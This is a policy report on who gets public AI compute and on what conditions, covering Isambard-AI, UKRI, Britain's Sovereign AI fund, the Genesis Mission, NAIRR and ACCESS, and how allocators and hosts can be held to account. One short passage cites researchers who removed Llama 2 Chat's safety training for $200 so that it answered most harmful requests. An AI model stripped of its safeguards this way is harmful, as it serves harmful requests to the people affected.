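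Britain's Isambard-AI has unusually detailed public rules. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, a team may use the machine only for the project it described when it applied. Bristol can check this by asking for information about the team's software and data. If Bristol or UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) thinks a team is breaking the terms, Bristol can suspend the team's access, and after a serious breach it can close accounts. It can also halt a running program to protect the machine or other users. The terms don't commit Bristol to checking any particular number of projects.

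UKRI enforces national priorities earlier, when it chooses projects. Its *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered about 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, roughly a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. Each project could ask for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours. Reviewers scored each proposal partly on how well it fitted the priorities, which were engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". The last category is broad enough to include new algorithms and software tools, so many AI researchers could fit their work into it.

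Each applicant reviewed up to five of the other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their chance of an award. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers and used partial lotteries to choose among strong ones. Those lotteries would allow the comparison of winners and losers suggested earlier, if UKRI follows up both groups.

Companies also had to put in money of their own. For a small company doing industrial research, free compute could make up at most 70% of the project's costs. If it received 100,000 GPU-hours worth $2 each, the calculation would be:

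$200,000 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $286,000 in total costs

The company would therefore have to find about $86,000. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limit falls to 45% and the company's part rises to about $244,000. This rule discourages companies from requesting compute they don't need, but it also excludes those that can't raise their part.

Conditions can still apply after compute is awarded. UKRI sets quotas on how fast projects use their hours, and it can pause projects to make room for "urgent national requirements". According to *Applying for Access*, from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), the centre isn't permitted to extend these projects or give them more hours, so a team that lost time to a pause would have to ask UKRI for more.

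### Publication, ethics and reporting

Isambard-AI's users keep the intellectual property they create, but they must promise to share their "useful results" with the public and others who could benefit. The terms don't define useful results, so a team could probably publish a paper describing its model and keep the weights private. NAIRR also requires open results. Governments can also encourage openness by choosing whom to support. In June 2026 Britain's AI minister announced funding for open-source developers' compute, according to Saran's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026).

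A rule that every model must be open would create a safety problem, because anyone can change a model once its weights are public. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open Meta model. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. An allocator that wants openness therefore needs an exception for dangerous models and someone qualified to decide when it applies.

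The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* for Isambard-AI, which reproduces parts of the funder's grant terms, forbids work that needs ethical approval from starting without it. But this rule applies only to "the Project", which the document defines as buying, installing and running the machine, expressly excluding the research that users do on it. Users still have to obey the law, and UKRI's 2026 call made ethics one of its four scoring criteria, although reviewers score a plan before anyone has trained a model.

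A stronger check would come later. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could require safety audit results before letting a customer run a model at large scale. A research funder could similarly hold back half of the GPU-hours until the team shares its safety test results. ACCESS already releases smaller awards in two halves, although it asks for a progress report rather than safety test results.

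UKRI can require Bristol to report on the machine's outputs and impacts for up to seven years after the grant ends in December 2029, which could mean until the end of 2036. Users must give Bristol the information it needs for this. UKRI can also demand a final report, and it won't consider another application from the grant holder while that report is overdue. This penalty is easy to enforce, but it falls on the person at Bristol who holds the grant. A user who doesn't plan to use the machine again has much less reason to provide information.

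### Security and nationality

Bristol restricts use of Isambard-AI by nationals of certain countries. Its terms don't list the countries but refer to UK sanctions, American export controls and research-security principles. Teams may send and receive data only at approved locations, and they can't use the machine for work above the government's lowest security classification, OFFICIAL. Researchers travelling abroad may be unable to log in, and BriCS gives compliance rules as one reason.

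Hosts can enforce rules about a user's employer or location more easily than rules about purpose. A form or a network filter can check where someone works or is located, but checking whether code matches a proposal takes an expert. ACCESS enforced rules about affiliation in 2025, when it closed the accounts of users with ties to listed foreign entities. But a person's nationality or employer is weak evidence of what they plan to do with a GPU. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls can block harmless research and leave researchers from some backgrounds feeling targeted.

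### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

In April 2026 the British government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million unit that invests in start-ups like a venture capital fund. It also gives some of them up to 1 million free GPU-hours each on the national supercomputers, worth up to $2 million at $2 an hour. The first six recipients included Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases, and Cosine, which builds coding agents for defence and other regulated work.

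The unit's main condition is that applicants do substantial AI research and development in the UK. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for judging applicants: importance to the country, technical quality and ambition, a plan for growth, and a real need for compute. Companies that get access also go through background checks and must obey copyright law.

The government also agreed a right of first refusal on future investments with some of the six companies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Such a right usually lets its holder invest before the company can accept the money from someone else. The department said this creates a "pathway from early support to follow-on funding", Computer Weekly reported in *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing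 and drug discovery AI startups*. Neither account gives the price, the size of the stake or how long the right lasts.

There is a good case for this condition because it gives the public a chance to share in the gains if public GPUs help a start-up become valuable. The start-up also doesn't have to give up any shares when it receives the compute. But other investors may be reluctant to spend weeks negotiating a deal that the government can then take. The condition could also affect who gets access, because a fund that hopes to invest later has a reason to prefer companies that could make money over those whose research would benefit most from the compute.

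These terms didn't deter many start-ups. By June, over 200 applicants had asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That averages about 335,000 GPU-hours each, and the total is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The unit responded by doubling the compute it offers, but didn't give the new total. With so many applicants, the government can accept losing a few that dislike its terms.

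The fund seems to conflict with Bristol's published rules, which forbid "any commercial use" of Isambard-AI and require users to make all results freely available. Start-ups hope to sell what they build, but they may have separate contracts, or officials may count their work as research until a product is on sale. The UK government seems to make this distinction in its Rapid Access route, which supports AI products "prior to market launch". Either way, a founder who read only the public terms could reasonably conclude that the company wasn't allowed to apply.

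### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme, launched in November 2025, to speed up science with AI. The department awards money for research through the programme's main call for proposals, so the conditions affect who can hire people to use computers as well as who gets time on them.

The call for the $293 million mentioned earlier opened on 17 March 2026, according to the official listing, *The Genesis Mission* (2026). Applicants had to choose from 21 topics, divided into roughly 99 focus areas, in fields such as fusion, quantum science and biotechnology. Teams seeking the larger Phase II awards, worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, also needed at least one partner from a national laboratory and one from industry, according to Mississippi State University's guidance to its researchers, *Genesis Mission*.

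Teams had little time to find partners. NJIT's *The Genesis Mission* gives 28 April as the deadline for Phase II letters of intent, six weeks after the call opened. The letter had to name the senior staff and estimate the yearly budget. Full applications were due three weeks later. A university that already worked with a national laboratory could build on that work, but one that didn't had to find two partners and agree with them on who would do what.

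Despite the rush, the call drew the largest response to a funding opportunity in the department's history, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Of the 278 projects announced in July, universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four.

The department chose 12 more Phase II projects in October for $159 million, or about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* names seven universities in these projects, including MIT, Harvard and UC San Diego. All seven are R1 universities, the group that does the most research. This fits Allen and Taufer's concern about quick deadlines, but R1 universities would probably win most awards of this size even if everyone had a year to apply. Figures on who applied and who abandoned an application would be better evidence.

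Smaller Phase I projects can apply for Phase II money by 17 December. Those announced in July had almost five months to prepare. The Department of Energy added six more Phase I projects on 8 October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If the December deadline also applies to these six, they have ten weeks to start work, get some results and write a much bigger proposal.

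### Access donated by companies

AI companies donate access to their models as credits, which cover a certain amount of use, or as seats, which give named people an account. The company sets the conditions and can make them stricter for riskier work. For example, verification under Anthropic's programme for life scientists normally lasts a year, but only about six months for high-risk uses.

Researchers who receive such an award aren't always allowed to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls this the "authorization gap". A company can approve a professor under its own rules, but the professor's university may have separate rules on data, contracts and student use.

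Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing time, including NAIRR and several from OpenAI and Anthropic. Across all ten, she found just three hidden requirements that only a university could meet, though she had expected many. Missing information was a bigger problem. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about how people used it or what came of it. Lavinda couldn't establish from the public terms of eight or nine programmes that a winner could start the intended work without the university's involvement.

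The last figure is the least reliable. AI models did the coding in two separate passes, which agreed on this question for only five of the ten programmes. The figure also includes unclear cases, so it doesn't mean that researchers in eight programmes were blocked.

Lavinda also followed her own case at an unnamed American university. She had been awarded a 25-seat workspace for her research group, including supervised students. The university's policy was that staff should contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She did so, and limited her request to public or unrestricted scientific information. She received an automatic reply with a ticket number. Eighteen days later, nobody had approved or refused the request or asked for more documents, and she still had no answer when the paper came out.

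One case can't show how common such delays are, and the university may have had good reasons to be careful. Somebody has to read the company's terms and decide which students and data the approval covers. But the company could count those 25 seats as awarded while the group had no permission to use them as planned. Lavinda recommends that programmes record how many winners ever start, how long they take to start, and whether they are still working after a set time such as 90 days. Universities could help by naming the person who decides and saying how long a decision should take.

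The same problem can arise with public machines. Anyone who accepts Isambard-AI's terms promises that they have the authority to sign for their whole institution. Many researchers probably lack that authority unless they have asked the university's lawyers first.

### Compute for AI safety research

Isambard-AI was partly meant for AI safety research. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, which sets out what the government is paying for, describes about 5,300 AI chips to support research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", as well as general academic research. The access principles in the grant terms list AI safety research first among their purposes and name the government's own AI safety team, then called the Frontier Model Taskforce, as a user.

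Neither document sets aside a share of the machine for safety. UKRI's 2026 call didn't list safety as a priority either, so a university safety team would have had to apply under a broader heading such as AI for scientific discovery. Sovereign AI lists "trust & assurance" among its interests, but only for start-ups. The government team may use a lot of Isambard-AI or very little, since either would be consistent with the grant.

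A fixed share would be easy to calculate. Five per cent of Isambard-AI would be about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections nearly 600 times. To avoid arguments like those over OpenAI's 20% pledge, the funder would also have to say when the hours are due, which research counts as safety, and what happens to unused hours. Sastry and colleagues point out that extra compute helps only if there are people who can use it well, so a large reserve in a small field might sit idle.

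OpenAI's offer of NAIRR credits for safety and related research is worth up to $1 million. Researchers can use credits to test how a model behaves, but they need GPUs to study its weights or train it differently. Neither the British grant documents nor OpenAI's offer shows what safety researchers achieved with the compute, and the number of credits awarded wouldn't show that either.

### How far the conditions reach

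Conditions work best on projects that can't easily get compute elsewhere, and whether they can depends mostly on their size. The table uses the H100 speed and the price of $2 an hour from the earlier sections.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost of renting |
|---|---|---|
| Train the 7-billion-parameter model | 4,100 | $8,200 |
| Train AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Under 70,000 | Under $140,000 |
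| Use the largest award in UKRI's 2026 call | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | $139 million |

A lab that dislikes a host's terms could rent 4,100 GPU-hours from a cloud company for less than the price of a small car. Few university labs could afford $2.8 million, so a funder has real influence over projects of that size. The last row shows the amount of compute above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report general AI models. Even the largest UKRI award would provide only about 2% of that compute, so conditions on public research machines can't do much to control the most powerful general models.

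Such limits could matter more for specialised models. The same order set a limit 1,000 times lower for models trained on biological sequences, because someone could use them to design weapons. That is about 70,000 GPU-hours, well within a large research award. Some dangerous work needs far less compute, as the $200 change to Llama 2 shows. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls, since monitoring it would intrude on many people's privacy and still miss much of the risk. Other laws would have to address that risk.

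Even on a large project, reviewers judge a proposal and may never see the work. Suppose a team wins 200,000 GPU-hours for a model of plant proteins, trains it in 130,000 and uses the rest for something else. The scheduler's records would show only that the project used its full award. Staff could look at the code and data, but that takes time and expertise, and researchers may have good reasons to keep unpublished work private. Hosts could inspect a few large projects at random, which would take less work than watching everyone and still give teams some reason to keep to their plans.

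Strict terms can also drive away good applicants, but someone who intends to misuse a shared computer can just accept them. Isambard-AI's users must cover certain legal claims that result from their work, while the University of Bristol, which runs the machine, limits most of its own liability to £1,000. A careful university may send those terms to its lawyers, and a small one may not have lawyers available.

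The large number of applicants for Sovereign AI and the Genesis Mission doesn't show how many people the conditions deterred, because it counts only those who decided the terms were worth it. A funder could ask people who started an application but never finished it why they stopped. If many gave up over a legal clause or a missing partner, and few because their project was unsuitable, the condition would be selecting applicants for their ability to handle paperwork.

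## How can those who control shared compute be held to account?

Researchers who think a panel, an official or a computing centre has made a bad decision usually have to send an email and wait, whereas a centre can lock them out within minutes if they break its rules. How far a complaint gets depends mostly on who made the decision.

### Expert panels

Panels of researchers are good at judging whether a project needs the compute hours its applicants have requested. Someone who has trained similar models can tell whether 200 training runs are too many, which a government official probably can't.

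The obvious danger is favouritism, and ACCESS has rules against it. Members of its panel can't review a request from their own university, a relative, a close friend, anyone they have published with in the past four years, or a thesis student or adviser from the past ten. Applicants can also name people who shouldn't review their request. Panel members with a conflict can see that the request exists but can't open it, and they leave the room while the others discuss it. Members who have submitted a large request of their own can't attend any of the meeting.

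These rules are better at identifying an applicant's friends than their rivals. A reviewer who is racing an applicant to the same result has no listed conflict if the two work at different universities and have never collaborated. ACCESS then relies on the reviewer to disclose the rivalry or on the applicant to name the reviewer in advance. The rules also do nothing about a bias that the whole panel shares, such as a preference for familiar methods.

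A panel's approval doesn't guarantee computing time. In May 2024, NSF announced the first 35 NAIRR projects. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that 50 had received positive reviews but there weren't enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. If the 35 came from those 50, 15 proposals with positive reviews were turned down, and the reviews wouldn't show why.

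When the ACCESS panel gives a large project less computing time than it asked for, the lead researcher has four weeks to appeal. The appeal goes back to the same reviewers if possible. The reviewers should respond within two weeks, and at least one must support the appeal before ACCESS can raise the award. A project that the panel rejected outright can't appeal and has to submit a revised request in the next round. If ACCESS cut the award by formula because the machines were oversubscribed, the appeal may have to wait for the next panel meeting, up to six months later.

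Researchers who apply to NSF for a grant have stronger rights on paper. Under NSF's *Non-Award Decisions and Transactions*, a rejected applicant has 90 days to ask a senior official to reconsider. That official, or a substitute who had no part in the first review, should answer within 45 days. The applicant's university then has 60 days to take the case to NSF's deputy director, who has 30 days to make a final decision. If everyone takes the full time, the process lasts more than seven months:

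90 + 45 + 60 + 30 = 225 days

By then ACCESS would have held another round, so a lab that needs GPUs may find a quick answer from the original reviewers more useful than a slow one from independent reviewers. ACCESS could offer both speed and independence by keeping its two-week limit and sending each appeal to panel members who hadn't reviewed the request.

### Government officials

Officials can weigh one field against another and direct computing time to places that have little of it, which a panel reading one proposal at a time can't do. They also answer, at least indirectly, to the voters who pay for the machines.

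But officials can make decisions for political reasons or without giving reasons, as NSF did when it tried to move the Wyoming supercomputer. They can also write rules that ignore individual cases. For example, a rule about affiliation can prevent a retired scientist from extending an ACCESS project, however good the science is.

Officials also make NAIRR's rules, and other officials review their work. NAIRR's steering committee consists of representatives from the federal agencies that contribute resources, according to NAIRR Pilot. The committee appoints a programme office, also made up of federal officials, which sets policy on allocations and awards. The committee reviews the office's work.

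An applicant whom a policy excludes can succeed only if the policy changes, which usually means persuading the agency or a member of Congress, or going to court. Showing that a reviewer made a mistake won't get the decision reversed.

### Host institutions

Staff at the host know the machine best and can act fastest. If someone steals a student's password and uses the account to mine cryptocurrency, staff need to close the account that night.

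The same people may write a rule, decide who has broken it and hear any complaints. A host can also treat some projects more leniently than others. In 2024, when NERSC took back hours from projects that had fallen behind, it exempted projects in its director's reserve, educational and exploratory projects, and one other government programme. There may have been good reasons, but the exemption made hours from the director's reserve safer than most others.

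A suspended user can write to the help desk or ask the lead researcher to intervene. ACCESS's allocation policy does not describe any way to appeal if a host refuses to exchange a project's credits for time on its machine.

### Ostrom's principles and the users

The users could also run a shared computer themselves. The best-known argument for this arrangement comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In 1968 Garrett Hardin had argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets the full benefit of adding another animal but bears only part of the damage. Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, and found that many communities had avoided this for centuries by making and enforcing their own rules. In 1990 she set out eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share.

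Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies these principles to shared data, models and computers, including NAIRR. Five of them bear most directly on accountability:

| Ostrom's principle | How NAIRR compares |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Clear rules: the work must involve AI and the team must belong to an eligible US organisation |
| Most people affected by a rule can help change it | Weak: federal officials set policy and users give feedback |
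| Those who monitor use are users or answer to them | Mixed: hosts record the hours people use, but answer mainly to funders |
| Penalties start small and rise with the offence | Depends on the host |
| People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Depends on the host |

Garrido-Merchán finds NAIRR strong on monitoring but lacking in self-government, because administrators decide who is eligible and who gets computing time. The paper relies on the NAIRR task force's 2023 plan, so its assessment applies more to the design than to the programme that followed. Garrido-Merchán describes the paper's ratings of the whole field as "a map, not a measurement".

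The assessment of monitoring seems too favorable. Ostrom's principle requires monitors who are accountable to the users, but users can't monitor the allocators nearly as well as hosts can monitor users.

Comparing a supercomputer to a pasture also has limits. A host can refuse strangers an account, whereas it can be hard for a village to keep them off its grazing land. Running a cluster at full capacity today doesn't reduce what it can do tomorrow, as overgrazing can spoil next year's grass. Accounts and schedulers already prevent most of the overuse that worried Hardin, so Ostrom's work is more useful for deciding who should write the scheduler's rules.

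Ostrom also recommended gradual penalties for people who break the rules. The storage policy of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is close to this, since an offending project first loses priority and only later has its jobs stopped. Garrido-Merchán finds that gradual penalties are among the least developed parts of shared AI projects in general.

### What NAIRR's users will be able to do

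NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for organisations to run NAIRR's new Operations Center, requires a User Forum with an elected chair and board that are independent of the center. The forum will let users share advice and tell the center what they need. But the center designs the forum's initial structure, and the call gives the forum no power to change a rule or reopen a rejected request.

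The forum can ask how the center will handle allocations and user support. The center must give NSF a plan for this within a year of the award, and may do the work by itself or with the teams that do it now. NSF has removed one possible conflict of interest by not funding the center to run the competitions that decide which machines join the programme. If the center takes over matching projects to machines, it will still need rules for requests to use the machines at San Diego and Texas, because San Diego and Texas run the center.

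NSF will review the center's performance after two years and can later consider it for another five-year award. If NSF asked the forum for evidence at the two-year review, users would have some influence even without a vote.

### Why not let the users decide?

People who already have access may vote to keep it. On the American national machines, about 71% of users came from R1 universities in the decade before NAIRR. If each user had one vote, users from those universities could outvote everyone else, and if votes were allocated by computing time, they would have about 75%. Newcomers would have to take complaints to their competitors, and researchers who had never got onto a machine would have no vote, although the national programmes are partly meant for them.

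Garrido-Merchán describes similar failures in online organisations that give people votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own. Wealthy members can take control, and few of the others vote.

Taxpayers also have a claim, since they pay for most of the public machines. They may want more computing time for small colleges or medical research, even if current users would rather have shorter queues. Another of Ostrom's principles supports their claim by linking what people may take from a resource to what they contribute in money, labour or materials.

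These objections are strongest against letting users set the budget or choose whose requests succeed, and weaker against letting them help set everyday rules, such as how long a job may run or how much warning a user gets before losing data. Users know most about these rules and suffer most when they are bad. A board could vote on the rules, with some seats reserved for small institutions and for people whose requests had failed.

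### Public lists with the failures missing

ACCESS publishes the lead researcher, institution, title and abstract of every project that gets computing time. It keeps requests and reviews confidential, and panel members with a conflict of interest can't see them. Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities with a shared AI computer, publishes project reports.

A published list of awards lets outsiders see who won, but they can't tell from it whether the competition was fair. Suppose a list shows 80 awards to large universities and 20 to small colleges. If each group sent in 100 requests, the large universities succeeded 80% of the time and the small colleges only 20%, a good reason to look for bias. If the small colleges sent in only 25 requests, both groups had the same success rate, and the programme should ask why so few small colleges applied.

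Researchers have good reason to keep a failed proposal private, since it may contain an idea they still hope to use. An allocator could keep proposals private and still publish the number of requests, the success rate and the average cut for each type of institution. NSF expects NAIRR's new portal to show usage statistics, including by field of science and institution. These should help show who uses the hours, but not who applied for them and was turned down.

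### Suspension and lost data

The terms that individual users accept give them very little protection. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the organisations that grant access, the hosts and a project's own lead researcher are "entitled to regulate, suspend or terminate your access". Under Empire AI's terms, breaking the rules may lead to suspension or termination "at any time without notice". Empire AI can also change its terms without notice, so a user could break a new rule before learning of it.

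Neither document commits the host to giving a reason, reviewing the suspension by a set date, or letting someone outside the host hear a complaint. Security can justify closing an account without warning, but it rarely justifies refusing to explain afterwards. A host could suspend someone immediately and still promise an explanation within a few days and a review by someone who hadn't made the decision.

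NASA gives the organisations that hold its research awards much more protection. According to its *Termination Appeal Guidance* (2025), NASA notifies the recipient that it intends to end an award, but doesn't end it until it has decided the appeal or the deadline for appealing has passed. The protection was stronger until June 2025, because NASA promised to wait until the recipient had used up every appeal, including any in court.

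Empire AI is more generous when an allocation runs out. Users keep access to a free, low-priority queue for three months. After the first month, Empire AI asks them to reduce their files to 100 gigabytes. After the second, it warns them that it will delete their account and everything in it in one month. The saved training run for the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, at about 112 gigabytes, would be slightly over the 100-gigabyte limit, but the finished weights would fit easily.

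That timetable doesn't protect users whom Empire AI suspects of misuse, because it can delete their files without notice. It also makes no backups, so a mistaken accusation could destroy the only copy of a student's work. ACCESS likewise tells users to back up their own data, but that doesn't help someone who has already lost access.

NLR reserves the right to "remove any data at any time". After closing an account, it can also pass the user's files to someone else, such as the leader of a similar project. Passing on the files helps a project continue when a student leaves, but the student may lose control of unpublished work.

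### Why hosts have a better chance in court

When NSF tried to take the Wyoming center away from UCAR, the consortium that runs it, UCAR had agreements with NSF and a letter announcing the decision, so a judge could ask whether NSF had given adequate reasons. The San Diego center would have some of the same advantages in a dispute over NAIRR, because it also has a cooperative agreement with NSF. But NSF has made continued funding depend on the agency's priorities, the center's performance and the money available.

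An individual user would have a much weaker case in court. ACCESS makes users accept its policy every year, and the policy doesn't guarantee that any machine will be available. The organisation that closes an account is often a university, and the federal law that requires agencies to justify their decisions generally doesn't apply to universities. Suing may also cost more than the computing time is worth, since a lab could replace 4,100 lost GPU-hours for about $8,200. The lab's allocation might expire before a judge heard the case.

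This is an inference from the documents, since the Wyoming lawsuit was about control of a whole centre. Individual researchers can win in court, as University of California researchers did when federal agencies cancelled their grants. A user might therefore have a better case if NSF had ordered the host to close their account. Wyoming's users also benefited when UCAR won, because the centre kept its operator. But a host's agreement with NSF doesn't help a user the host itself has locked out.
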